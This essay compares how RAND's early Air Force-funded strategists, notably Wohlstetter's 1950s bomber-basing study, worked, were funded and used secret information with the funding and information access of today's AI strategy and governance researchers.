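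In 1947 John Williams, who ran RAND's mathematics department, argued that scientists had succeeded with small parts of warfare and might be able to treat the whole subject the same way. Hounshell calls RAND's goal a "science of warfare". Paxson's team finished its study soon after Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The team had compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single-strike campaign. The answer was a huge fleet of cheap bombers, much like those of the Second World War.

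The calculation left out how little bomb material the United States had. Suppose, for illustration, that a cheap bomber costs $1 million and reaches its target half the time, while an advanced one costs $3 million and gets through 90% of the time. If each carries one bomb, the cheap aircraft looks better, because a million dollars buys 0.5 delivered bombs with it and only 0.3 with the advanced one. But if the country owns only 100 bombs, the cheap bombers will deliver 50 of them and the advanced ones 90. Assuming a single strike also favours cheap aircraft, because more of them are lost and the calculation leaves out the later strikes they could have flown.

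Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated the study, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whom Hounshell quotes. They had wanted RAND to recommend a bomber far better than any in service. That preference was partly professional taste and would have been a poor reason on its own to reject the analysis, but the shortage of bombs was a much better one.

RAND's staff came to call the underlying difficulty the specification problem. Before analysts can find the best bomber force, they must decide what "best" means, which might be damage per dollar, damage per bomb or the number of crews who come home. They must also ask whether anyone can maximise such a quantity in something as uncertain as a nuclear war. More computing power doesn't help, because even an exact ranking of 400,000 combinations is worthless if the score measures the wrong thing.

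Ed Barlow, an engineer who had designed radar, led the next attempt, a study of how to defend the United States against air attack. He drew a flow chart of the whole problem and appointed experts for each box, covering fighter design, ground radar, bombing tactics and more than a dozen other specialities. RAND credits the team with anticipating the Army's Hawk anti-aircraft missile, but Hounshell counts the study as another failure because it didn't produce a workable general method. RAND then gave up on a general theory of air warfare. An internal document recommended concentrating on "key component problems in which large payoffs may exist". One such problem was where to base the bombers.

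### A question about where to put bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bases. Its main bomber, the B-47, could attack a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Targets in the Soviet industrial heartland were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) describes the Air Force's plan for 1956. About 1,600 B-47s would spend peacetime mostly at some thirty bases in the United States. When war began, the combat-ready ones would move overseas and fight from there.

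Most planners assumed they would have enough warning to launch their bombers before the Soviet attack arrived. The expected answer was therefore a list of sites from which the bombers could attack most efficiently. By that measure, the closest bases are the best. Bombers there need less fuel and fewer tankers, and they can enter the Soviet Union from the south, where they would have more darkness to hide in and Soviet fighters would have to spread out. They can also fly more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that bombers based overseas could perhaps strike over 2.5 times as often as the same bombers based at home. They added that whether this mattered depended on how the campaign developed over time.

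The team's important change was to assume that the Soviet Union would attack first. Wohlstetter and colleagues looked at four distances: from the base to the target, to the best point for entering Soviet defences, to the source of supplies, and to the Soviet bases from which an attack might come. The first two favoured bases near the Soviet Union, but the fourth did not, because when American bombers are close to the enemy, "so also is his power to attack us." Soviet light bombers could reach one-third of the planned overseas operating bases, and medium bombers could reach all of them. On most bases, one 40-kiloton bomb landing with ordinary accuracy would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft parked in the open.

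The bases in the United States were also in danger. Eighteen were near a coast or the Canadian border and would have less than two hours' warning. The team estimated that a single mass attack, with 120 bombs aimed at Strategic Air Command, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers based there. With adequate warning, the loss would be under 20 per cent.

This changed what the analysts counted. For example, they worked out what would happen if the Air Force added radar, fighters and blast protection to its overseas bases. With these defences included, each bomber it bought would cost 30 per cent more, but each bomber that survived to fight would cost 35 per cent less. These figures imply that the share of bombers surviving would double. An analyst who counted only the bombers bought would have seen the defences as a waste.

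### Four ways of basing the bombers

The team compared four systems. In the first, bombers operated in wartime from bases close to the Soviet Union, as the Air Force had planned, but with better defences. In the second, they operated from overseas bases farther back. In the other two, bombers were based in the United States. Tanker aircraft refuelled them in the air in one, and in the other they landed briefly at overseas bases to refuel.

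The table gives the team's estimates for three of these systems. The first three columns of figures show the three-year cost, in billions of dollars, of destroying a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets while under attack. In a low attack the Soviets aim 30 atomic bombs at Strategic Air Command, in a moderate one 120, and in a high one 240. The last column shows how many targets each system could destroy for $40 billion under a moderate attack.

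| System | Low attack | Moderate attack | High attack | Targets destroyed for $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 501 |
| Advanced overseas bases | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 | 165 |
| Home bases, refuelling in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 | 88 |

Refuelling in the air was expensive because it took so many tankers. At a radius of 3,600 nautical miles, a B-47 force with tankers cost three times as much as it did at 1,750, and at 5,200 it cost ten times as much. Advanced overseas bases were expensive because so many bombers would be destroyed on the ground. To complete its mission under a heavy attack, the Air Force would need 3,020 spare B-47s to replace them. The recommended system, refuelling on the ground, would cut that to 913, so it was much less vulnerable but hardly safe.

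Bases farther back did worst. The better of the two versions the team tested cost $32 billion under a low attack and $50.2 billion under a moderate one. Distance makes bases safer against conventional bombing because it limits how often the enemy can return, but a single atomic bomb is enough to wreck parked aircraft. These bases were still outside the American radar network, so they had too little warning to get the bombers away.

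Refuelling on the ground overseas worked because the bombers wouldn't stay long. To attack bombers refuelling in Britain, the Soviet Union would have to detect them, decide to strike, prepare its aircraft and fly there. Air Force intelligence thought this would take at least four and a half hours, and the bombers needed a base near enemy territory for only two or three. The Air Force could make the enemy's task harder by having more bases than it needed, using them in an irregular order, sending out feints and parking dummy B-47s on empty runways. The bases themselves would also be hard to destroy. The team estimated that the Soviet Union would need about 300 very large bombs to be reasonably confident of putting 35 bases out of action in a system of 60.

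The last column of the table shows a wider gap than the others because Soviet defences could shoot down only so many aircraft at a time. With $40 billion, the Air Force could have 3,137 B-47s ready to attack under the recommended system, compared with 1,000 if it used advanced overseas bases or 655 if it used tankers. The largest force would overwhelm the defences and lose a smaller share of its aircraft.

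The team faced the specification problem too, since it had no better claim than Paxson to know the one right measure of success. It therefore checked whether its answer held under different measures. Refuelling on the ground was best whether the analysts fixed the job and compared costs or fixed the budget and compared results, and it was best against all three levels of Soviet attack. They also tested what would happen if the Air Force planned for one level of Soviet strength and met a higher one. In that case, the system with tankers destroyed 13 targets, the advanced bases 67, and the recommended system about 265. Because the answer held under so many assumptions, it was much more useful to a planner than the top entry in a list of 400,000.

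Most of the comparisons involved only one kind of target, Soviet industry. Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that advanced bases would be better for attacking moving armies, where the targets change quickly, and would look better if Soviet nuclear forces turned out to be much smaller than expected. The system also depended on allies granting landing rights, though the team thought allies would accept small refuelling stations more readily than large permanent bases.

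### What the team recommended, and how others remember it

The main recommendation was to keep the bombers' operating bases in the United States and use the planned overseas bases only for refuelling. The bombers would escape an attack by taking off before it arrived, which required better radar and a faster decision. The team proposed that the bombers take off automatically when radar showed a set number of unidentified aircraft, with the threshold low enough to cause two or three false alarms a year. It also wanted the Air Force to separate escaping from preparing to attack, because under the existing plan crews with enough warning would load a month's supplies for overseas operations before taking off.

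Later accounts often get the team's advice wrong. Prasad and Schneider write that the team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, dispersed among several places. This omits the overseas refuelling stops, and the team had concluded that splitting bomber units among more American bases would usually cost more than it saved. They also call Wohlstetter a political scientist, although he trained in mathematical logic. RAND's own anniversary history contains errors too. One essay in it says the plan would have made the Air Force rely more on long-range bombers and tankers, but the team calculated that its system would need somewhat fewer tankers than the Air Force already planned to buy. Another says the team advised protecting the force by hardening structures. The team did recommend that for fuel stores and other fixed equipment, but it found that shelters could not be relied on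 to protect bombers from large bombs.

These mistakes all make the recommendation simpler and more dramatic than it was. It wasn't entirely new, because the Air Force already planned to fly its heavy bombers from home and use overseas bases only as stops along the way. The team contributed the evidence that the much larger force of medium bombers should do the same, and the reason why.

### How the Air Force responded

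RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) briefly recounts how the study reached the Air Force. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked the team to speed up its work. The team finished in 1953 and briefed people throughout the Air Staff and at various commands. An Air Staff committee examined the findings and reported that September. RAND later listed the committee's report among several studies that had found Strategic Air Command vulnerable to a devastating attack.

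The strongest resistance came from Strategic Air Command, whose commander, General Curtis LeMay, had supervised RAND in its first years. According to Prasad and Schneider, LeMay feared that he would lose some control over the bombers to the rest of the Air Force if they were based in the United States. He proposed several alternatives, none of which dealt fully with the danger. Wohlstetter went over his head to the Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, and to General Nathan Twining, who in this account accepted the recommendations in full.

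Other evidence suggests that the Air Force accepted them only in part. Wohlstetter and colleagues noted in 1954 that the Air Force had begun planning for some B-47 wings to fly from the United States and refuel overseas, but the anniversary history says it resisted the advice at the time. RAND reported in 1956 that the warning system still had large holes, many bomber units were outside its protection, and the force was too slow to escape. It wrote that there were plans to do something about most of these weaknesses, "but not enough in any of them." It recommended some fifty measures, at a cost of about 5 per cent of what the government already planned to spend on Strategic Air Command and its defence.

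That report dealt with newer Soviet bombers and missiles as well as the dangers of 1954, and RAND had an interest in showing that the problem needed more study. So it doesn't prove that the Air Force had ignored the earlier advice, but it makes it hard to believe that the Air Force had fully accepted that advice. The report also helps explain the complacency. In official war games, the Soviet attack usually devastated the United States without preventing a devastating reply. RAND pointed out that the games had often fixed the amount of warning in advance, when a sensible enemy would try to reduce it.

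The report's most lasting effect came later and in a different form. Two months before the full report was published, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) had already concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that its defences would be useless against intercontinental missiles. By 1956 RAND was recommending shelters for bombers, because early missiles would often miss by enough for a strong shelter to survive. Around 1960 Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the report, argued that the Air Force should move its Atlas missiles from launchers above ground to underground silos. According to the anniversary history, this was when the Air Force finally took the advice. But a silo is a hardened shelter, which the 1954 report had found inadequate for bombers. The Air Force had adopted the report's question of what would survive an attack, though the answer had changed by then.

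### What the second team did differently

The most important difference is that Wohlstetter's team changed the question it had been given. A contractor who simply answered the Air Force's request would have delivered a list of sites, perhaps a very good one. RAND's rules made the change possible. In recollections collected in *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), Barlow says that RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, felt strongly that the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, when to finish or what to conclude. Paxson had the same freedom under Collbohm, but his study still failed. The freedom to change a question helps only if someone notices that the question is wrong, which no rule can ensure.

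Time also mattered. The work ran from the summer of 1951 to the spring of 1954, but the team had its main finding in well under a year. A sponsor who wanted only an answer might have stopped paying in 1952. The team spent much of the remaining time checking the result against different assumptions, which made it hard to dismiss. Afterwards the same people moved on to missiles without waiting for a new request from the Air Force.

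The team was also small. Wohlstetter named three others who shared responsibility for the report, and wrote that few people had taken part directly. Paxson and Barlow each led their studies too, so having one leader can't be the whole explanation. But Barlow had to combine the work of more than a dozen groups of experts, each with its own box on the chart. Four people can more easily see that a finding about one part of a problem, such as how quickly parked bombers would be destroyed, should change the aim of the whole study.

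But a small team would have achieved much less on its own. In his acknowledgements Wohlstetter thanked colleagues for help with air defence, construction costs and flight paths, and wrote that the study owed a great deal to RAND's other systems analyses, including the two on air defence. A separate RAND team also checked his findings about the bombers at home. So the successful study drew partly on the large ones that had disappointed their sponsors. Wallsten's proposed institute, with fourteen scholars who choose their own questions, would be more like Wohlstetter's team than like RAND, and its scholars would have few colleagues to borrow from.

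Two studies can't establish any of this firmly. Wohlstetter may have been a better strategist than Paxson, and he had the advantage of working after RAND had learned what went wrong the first time. Hounshell also warns that the fame of the base study has distorted the history of RAND, most of whose work was nothing like it. But the comparison does show that money, clearances and clever people were not enough, because Paxson had all of them.

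## Who paid, for how long and on what terms

The Air Force funded both Paxson and Wohlstetter, so money alone can't explain why Wohlstetter's study succeeded and Paxson's failed. But RAND got another chance partly because the Air Force kept paying after Paxson's study failed and Barlow's disappointed. A sponsor that judged each project separately might have stopped. Some AI strategists also have a good deal of money, but it comes from different people on different terms.

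### The Air Force contract

General Arnold pledged $10 million in 1945, roughly $180 million at today's consumer prices. At $300,000 each, the top of the range Wallsten budgets for a senior scholar, that would pay two hundred professionals for three years. RAND had about that many within two years. Buildings, computers and outside contractors would have used up the money sooner.

Most of RAND's money went to engineering and physics rather than strategy. According to Hounshell, the missiles department had 29 per cent of the research budget in the first half of 1949, electronics had 20, aircraft 13 and nuclear physics 9. Mathematics, social science and economics, the departments closest to strategy, together had 29 per cent, and economics had the smallest share of any department, 6 per cent. Strategic thinking was therefore cheap by RAND's standards, although Wohlstetter's team could not have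 done its study without the engineers' work.

The contract described Project RAND as "a continuing program of scientific study and research", and an Air Force regulation made all of air warfare its subject. A RAND speaker said in about 1955 that General LeMay's office had written the key wording in 1946. RAND was to recommend "preferred" methods, which both sides took to mean those that gave the most capability for a given amount of resources. Within those limits RAND had a lot of freedom. According to RAND's 1996 anniversary essays, the founders wanted it to choose its own subjects "as much as possible".

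The limits mattered, though, because an analyst who asks how the Air Force can get the most from its budget is unlikely to ask whether the budget should be smaller. Wallsten cites work on the political control of agencies by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, who argue that sponsors influence an institution most when they create it and write its rules. RAND fits this pattern. The Air Force seldom needed to forbid a study, partly because it had defined RAND's job at the start.

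RAND's director, his deputies and the heads of the seven technical divisions reviewed the research programme together. Around 1954 the Air Force set up a group of senior officers to meet them twice a year, and it asked the Air Staff to list long-range problems suitable for RAND. RAND had already started or scheduled work on most of these problems. The speaker took this as proof that RAND understood the Air Force's needs. It could also mean that RAND's view of what was important had grown very close to the Air Force's.

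The Air Force also persuaded RAND to do research on logistics. RAND at first replied that it knew almost nothing about the subject and recommended another organisation, but gave in when the Air Force pressed its case.

Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, chaired RAND's board in the 1960s. In an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), he could not recall the Air Force ever refusing a study that RAND proposed. He still wanted enough money in the bank to run RAND for a year without government money, because he thought a group of very bright people was bound to offend the military or Congress eventually. He asked the Pentagon for a little extra on each job to build this reserve.

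RAND's other important backer was the Ford Foundation. Prasad and Schneider call Ford's support in 1948 a grant, but Hounshell describes a large interest-free loan and a promise to guarantee RAND's borrowing from commercial lenders. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* puts the operating capital this provided at $1 million. Ford's support was small compared with the Air Force's money, but it allowed RAND to leave Douglas Aircraft, and RAND also used it to construct its own building. In 1952 Ford expanded the loan so that RAND could study subjects further from the Air Force's concerns, such as industrial costs and social problems.

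### How much of its work RAND chose

Published figures for the Air Force's share of RAND's work seem to conflict. Prasad and Schneider, citing Bruce Smith's 1966 history of RAND, write that Air Force contracts made up 56 per cent of its work in the 1950s and other sponsors 7 per cent, which left more than a third for RAND's own agenda. But they also report that the Air Force provided 68 per cent of RAND's outside funding in 1959.

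The Air Force's 56 per cent is a share of all RAND's work, including the work RAND chose for itself, while its 68 per cent is a share only of the money that came from outside. Without the self-chosen work, the Air Force accounted for 56 parts in 63, or about 89 per cent, of what RAND did in the 1950s. That average is consistent with a share that began at 95 per cent and had fallen to 68 by 1959, as long as most of the drop came late in the decade.

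It is less clear who paid for the work RAND chose itself. Prasad and Schneider say that profits on Air Force contracts paid for it. For those profits to cover more than a third of RAND's work, RAND would have needed to make nearly 60 cents on every dollar it spent on contract research, which is hard to believe of a non-profit working for the government. The speaker of 1955 said only that contract earnings paid for most of "some related private research". More likely, the broad Air Force contract paid for much of the work RAND chose. If so, RAND's freedom depended on the Air Force's continued goodwill, which would explain why Stanton wanted a reserve.

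### What changed when RAND found more clients

The Air Force's budget shrank between 1955 and 1960, and in 1959 the Air Force froze RAND's. Prasad and Schneider think it did so partly to save money and partly because RAND's findings had annoyed it. RAND looked for other sponsors and found many, including NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency.

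Prasad and Schneider blame RAND's decline on the new clients, who brought more administration and were less tolerant of its informal style. Under one broad contract, managers could move people between studies as the work required. With the new clients, they had to fit researchers' time around several schedules and write formal staffing rules. A second client had already changed RAND on a smaller scale in the early 1950s, when the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of its nuclear physicists. The Commission's security rules eventually cut the physicists off from their colleagues.

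RAND's domestic work drew objections from a wider range of people. Its studies for the Air Force could make enemies too, but most of them were inside the Air Force. RAND studied police misconduct for the mayor of New York and found that fewer than 5 per cent of the officers charged with a crime or with abusing a citizen received anything worse than a reprimand. Police officers had come to see RAND as the mayor's mouthpiece, and after someone leaked the findings to The New York Times, pressure from the police unions forced RAND to withdraw its proposed reforms.

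Even so, the decline did not follow directly from the loss of Air Force money. In 1962, three years after the freeze, Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to rein in RAND. Hounshell quotes RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, as replying that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down. Zuckert's deputy gave in and restored the old terms, complaining that the Air Force had "a gun at our head". Collbohm could hardly have given that reply if RAND had already lost its special position.

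Hounshell traces RAND's break with the Air Force to politics. When Robert McNamara became Defense Secretary in 1961, he hired RAND people to install budgeting methods that the Air Force had rejected. His office also paid for RAND research that often contradicted the Air Force. The Air Force responded by building up its own analysts. In 1966 RAND decided to diversify, on this account partly because it was losing the Air Force as a client. In 1965 Collbohm had turned down a request for research on teaching, but the board disagreed with him and pushed him out in 1967.

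The dates also count against diversification as the main cause, at least for strategy. Wohlstetter, Schelling and the others had worked out nearly all the main nuclear ideas by 1961, before RAND moved into domestic policy. Prasad and Schneider accept that the loss of RAND's first generation of scientists played a part. Perhaps the biggest questions about nuclear strategy had also been answered. Prasad and Schneider's argument is more convincing about RAND's culture. RAND still took in over $350 million in 2022, but it had lost a sponsor who would pay for work before anyone knew what it would be.

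### Foundations and the universities

The university strategists needed much less money, because their universities already paid their salaries. Since the 1930s, the Rockefeller Foundation had supported Yale's Institute of International Studies, where Brodie wrote his first paper on the bomb. The Ford Foundation later gave the Institute for Strategic Studies in London its first grant. These grants paid for time, meetings and publication, but none could have paid for a study like Wohlstetter's, which needed the Air Force's data and dozens of specialists.

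Some university money came from the military too. Hounshell reports that RAND studied the Soviet economy with Harvard's Russian Research Center, which the Air Force also funded. A professor there could therefore depend on the same sponsor as RAND.

### Who pays for work on AI

The largest funder of AI strategy has been Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table compares RAND's initial funding with the funding Wallsten lists for three centres. Only the first two centres do work close to strategy. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London mostly studies the ethics of data and AI, but it shows how a foundation can set up an independent body.

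| Organisation | Main funder | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, from 1945 | US Army Air Forces | $10 million (roughly $180 million today) | Continuing contract on air warfare; RAND largely chose its subjects |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown, from 2019 | Open Philanthropy | More than $100 million in total through 2025 | Part of the university; sets its own research agenda and publishes its donors |
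| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2005–2024 | Open Philanthropy and others | About £1 million a year before 2018, then a grant of up to £13.3 million | Part of the philosophy faculty; some of the grant depended on hiring |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, London, from 2018 | Nuffield Foundation | £5 million over five years, then further support | Legally independent, with its own board |

CSET's total funding averages about $15 million a year, more than Wallsten's proposed institute would spend. Open Philanthropy's founding grant of $55 million over five years also gave it some security. Five years is longer than Wohlstetter's team needed for the base study, though Wallsten complains that existing centres depend on short grants.

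So at least one centre has had roughly the money and time that he thinks the field lacks. He says it has not produced the concepts he wants because its mission is to supply data and analysis on subjects such as export controls and the movement of skilled workers. That is reasonable, but it means that another well-funded centre would not necessarily do better. It would need to attempt a different kind of work, and its funder would have to accept that this might produce nothing useful for years.

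Other centres probably have less secure funding. Wallsten says that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also depends on short grants, as does RAND's AI work, which has no equivalent of the old Air Force contract. Philanthropic gifts help pay for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, though they are a small part of RAND's total income. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners* put them at $9.9 million in about 2020, which would be less than 3 per cent of the revenue RAND reported for 2022. But no government client commissioned the AGI centre's work, so donors matter much more to it than to the rest of RAND.

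Companies and governments also pay, though mostly for work other than strategy. Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI and provide much of its money, and it has produced a useful public database of AI incidents. Britain's first £100 million for its AI Security Institute went mainly on testing models. No government has given a group of AI strategists a broad subject and let them work out which questions to ask, as the Air Force did with RAND.

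### How Oxford closed an institute that had money

The Future of Humanity Institute failed despite having several funders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 to study the long-term risks facing humanity, and Wallsten calls it arguably the most influential group in the world on AI governance. Its donors included Elon Musk, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and Open Philanthropy. In 2018 it received the grant of up to £13.3 million.

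Two years later the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money. In 2023 the faculty declined to renew staff contracts, and in April 2024 the institute closed. In its final report, the institute blamed friction with the university's administration. Wallsten agrees, and thinks rules made for professors and degree programmes could not accommodate a centre with outside money and a higher public profile than its host department. Other accounts also mention controversies about the director, which Wallsten records in his appendix but leaves out of his main argument. Both explanations could be true, because a university is more likely to tolerate an awkward centre if its director isn't causing trouble, and a controversial director if the centre fits its rules.

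RAND had a similar problem with Douglas Aircraft but left after two years. It could leave because the Air Force wanted the work to continue and the Ford Foundation lent it the money to become independent. The Oxford institute's donors had enough money to fund a similar move, but the institute stayed. GovAI, which began inside the institute, survived the closure because it had become a separate nonprofit in 2021.

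A grant that depends on hiring is also worth much less if the host institution controls the hiring. This may be the most practical lesson for donors, who usually examine the people they fund more closely than those who can block the spending.

### One sponsor or one donor

Wallsten worries about relying on a single donor mainly because the money might stop. Other critics object more to the kind of research the money encourages. They say the field's largest donors share a concern about catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, and that researchers who care more about present harms such as discrimination find it harder to get funding.

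The usual reply, that donors do not tell researchers what to find, may well be true, but it answers only part of the criticism. RAND says this of its donors, and CSET sets its own agenda. Even a donor who never interferes with a study decides who gets five years of salary, and can choose people who already agree. RAND's mission likewise attracted people who already believed in it. Abella, whom Prasad and Schneider quote, wrote that RAND gave recruits no test of ideology because "none was needed."

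Historians have had a similar argument about military funding of American physics. Paul Forman (1987) claimed that the funding changed the content of physics as well as its scale. Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles, reviewing a later book that took the same line, objected that nobody had shown what path the research would otherwise have taken. They thought the money had mostly added to work already under way. Critics of AI donors face the same difficulty, because nobody can observe what AI strategists would be studying if Open Philanthropy had never existed. Without it, there might be fewer of them.

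Military agencies provided three-quarters of the money for AI research between 1954 and 1964, according to an estimate by the sociologist James Fleck that Hounshell cites. Because the agencies could skip the usual peer review, they quickly built up a few strong centres. RAND was an early site of this research. A dominant funder can help a young field by backing people a committee would have turned down, but it can also leave out people it doesn't know.

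RAND's early dependence on the Air Force shows that relying on one sponsor need not ruin an institution's work. But the Air Force dominated only RAND, not the whole field. The other services set up their own versions of RAND, including the Center for Naval Analyses, and professors had the support of their universities. An analyst who thought the Air Force was wrong could find another sponsor, though nearly all of these sponsors wanted the United States to win the Cold War.

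AI strategy has less of this protection, at least among think tanks and university centres. The same donor was the main funder of CSET and a leading funder of the Future of Humanity Institute, so a researcher who moved from one to the other would still have been subject to that donor's judgement. A second large donor with different views would probably help the field more than another grant from the first, even if the new donor paid for fewer people.

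## What secret information the strategists had, and who has the equivalent for AI

The Air Force gave RAND money and also access to secrets, which no foundation could have provided. According to American Heritage, doors in the Santa Monica building opened only to a special pass, the library had a top-secret section, and the staff played war games in a basement room that required its own clearance. The staff had this access without taking orders from officers. If it led them to their new ideas, AI strategists have a problem, because most of them work from public sources.

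### What the secrets added

The study of bomber bases is the best evidence that access mattered. Wohlstetter's team used the Air Force's own data, which no professor could have looked up. But the team had good information only about the American side. The Air Force knew rather little about Soviet bombers before U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, so the team tested its answer against small, medium and large attacks. The secrets that helped most were therefore facts the Air Force already had about its own forces, without having seen what they implied.

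Brodie learned something similar after General Vandenberg asked him in 1950 to review the Air Force's plans for bombing the Soviet Union. According to Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, Brodie expected to find a theory of how the bombing would win the war, and found none. Officers assumed that the Soviet Union would collapse after a "Sunday punch", but nobody had worked out why. Brodie came to think that the Air Force might gain more by sparing some cities at first, because the threat to destroy them later would give Soviet leaders a reason to stop. A scholar without a clearance could have had this idea, but he would probably have assumed that the generals had a better one in their secret plans.

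RAND's hydrogen bomb study gave its analysts about two years' start on the public. They worked on it in the winter before the first test of such a device, in November 1952, and most Americans learned how powerful the weapons were only after a larger test in March 1954. Brodie told Basil Liddell Hart, the British military writer, that he had in effect become Liddell Hart's follower on limited war early in 1952, when he learned that a test was coming and would probably succeed. A secret changed Brodie's mind, but Liddell Hart had reached the same view in Britain without American secrets. Once the facts were public, Kaufmann needed only months to publish his argument about credibility.

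Much of the other work needed no secret information. The US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project within a week of Hiroshima, and newspapers reported what the bomb had done, so Brodie had the facts he needed for his essay on deterrence. Schelling's theory of bargaining drew on everyday examples, and only his work on surprise attack owed much to RAND's classified studies. So secret information helped strategists less in forming concepts than in showing early on that a particular concept applied to real forces.

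### What a clearance did not reveal

Cleared analysts also lacked facts that would have changed their work. Strategic Air Command kept its actual war plans from almost all outsiders, including RAND. In 1957 Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer who was helping to lead a secret review of American defences, warned General LeMay that Soviet bombers could catch the American ones on the ground. By Sprague's account, which Fred Kaplan reports, LeMay was not worried. He said American aircraft were collecting intelligence around the clock, and if he saw the Soviets massing their bombers he would destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy.

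The story rests on one man's memory, and LeMay may have been showing off. If he meant it, RAND had spent years studying a danger that the commander in charge planned to escape by attacking first. His plan would also have given the Soviet Union a strong reason to attack before he did. Schelling, who had probably never heard of the conversation, published his analysis of this kind of mutual fear the following spring.

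After Sputnik, many American officials wrongly expected the Soviet Union to build far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between ten and twenty-five Soviet launchers. The true figure was about four. Most of RAND's strategists lacked the special clearance needed to see the satellite photographs.

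Wohlstetter published *The Delicate Balance of Terror* during the alarm over Soviet missiles. Its reasoning about second-strike forces holds however many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the urgency of its argument depended on that number. Someone who reasons well from wrong facts can produce a sound concept but bad advice about how much to spend and how soon.

### Two owners of AI's secrets

A nuclear strategist could in principle learn every American secret from one owner, the government. Secrets about AI are split between governments and companies. Governments collect intelligence on what foreign companies and armed forces are doing. Companies know which models they have built but not released, how they trained them and how well they protect them. Permission to see a government's secrets does not include permission to see a company's, or the reverse.

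For example, on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published figures on the company's models going back to 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data". He was answering OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released similar figures two weeks earlier. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train; public estimates had usually been too high.

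California and New York laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute to decide which models bring safety obligations on their developers, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold could miss strong models, and that since June the company had recommended one ten times lower. He acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's training figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which is why companies usually keep such figures secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

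Outsiders had been making policy forecasts without these figures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would pass 10^26. If other companies have become as economical with computing as Anthropic, fewer models than that will pass the higher threshold. Careful outsiders could see the direction of the change. Epoch AI, a research group, had pointed out that the first stage of training used 90 to 99 per cent of the computing when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that developers had since come to rely on other techniques too. But only the companies knew how far their models had fallen below the estimates.

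Some proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors could watch the few computing centres large enough to train a dangerous model. A day after the disclosure, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for such plans. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed because "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, so a dangerous one might still need a large centre. But he halved his own estimate of the hardware behind one family of Claude models, from the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips to 25,000. His position resembled that of Blackett, who judged the nuclear balance in the 1950s without American data. Nesov was a capable analyst, but he had to revise his estimate because the owner of the facts had chosen to release a few of them.

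Anthropic released this information selectively. It did not say how much computing any single model had taken, and it was arguing at the time for a particular way of slowing AI development. It also disclosed that it had built three models it had not released. On the company's version of a general capability index, the newest scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points above its best public model, at 179.4. Two successive public models earlier in the year were 4.7 points apart. OpenAI has an unreleased model too, so outsiders who judge the frontier by the models on sale will underestimate both companies.

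### Who can see what

The table shows roughly what each group can learn. Few people outside government see much of both columns.

| Group | Company secrets | Government secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of a frontier AI company | Their own company's, but not its rivals' | Few people have any |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Models for testing, some before release | Within reach through other parts of government |
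| The US government's AI centre | Models for testing, where companies agree | Within reach through other agencies |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Internal data, for a limited time and on the company's terms | None from this work |
| Organisations given restricted models | Use of the model | Depends on the organisation |
| Cleared think-tank staff | Usually none | Some, for particular projects |

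Company staff know the most about AI itself, but they can't freely discuss it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they handled sensitive information.

American rules also make it hard for these people to learn government secrets. To get a clearance, a contractor's employee needs an agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them for a particular job. The employer needs approval to handle classified work, and the applicant normally has to be an American citizen. These rules suit companies with defence contracts, which some AI companies have had, but not laboratories that recruit researchers from all over the world. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for faster clearances for people in the industry, and for classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker,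 2026) reported that by August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, so some company staff probably now hear things that the public does not.
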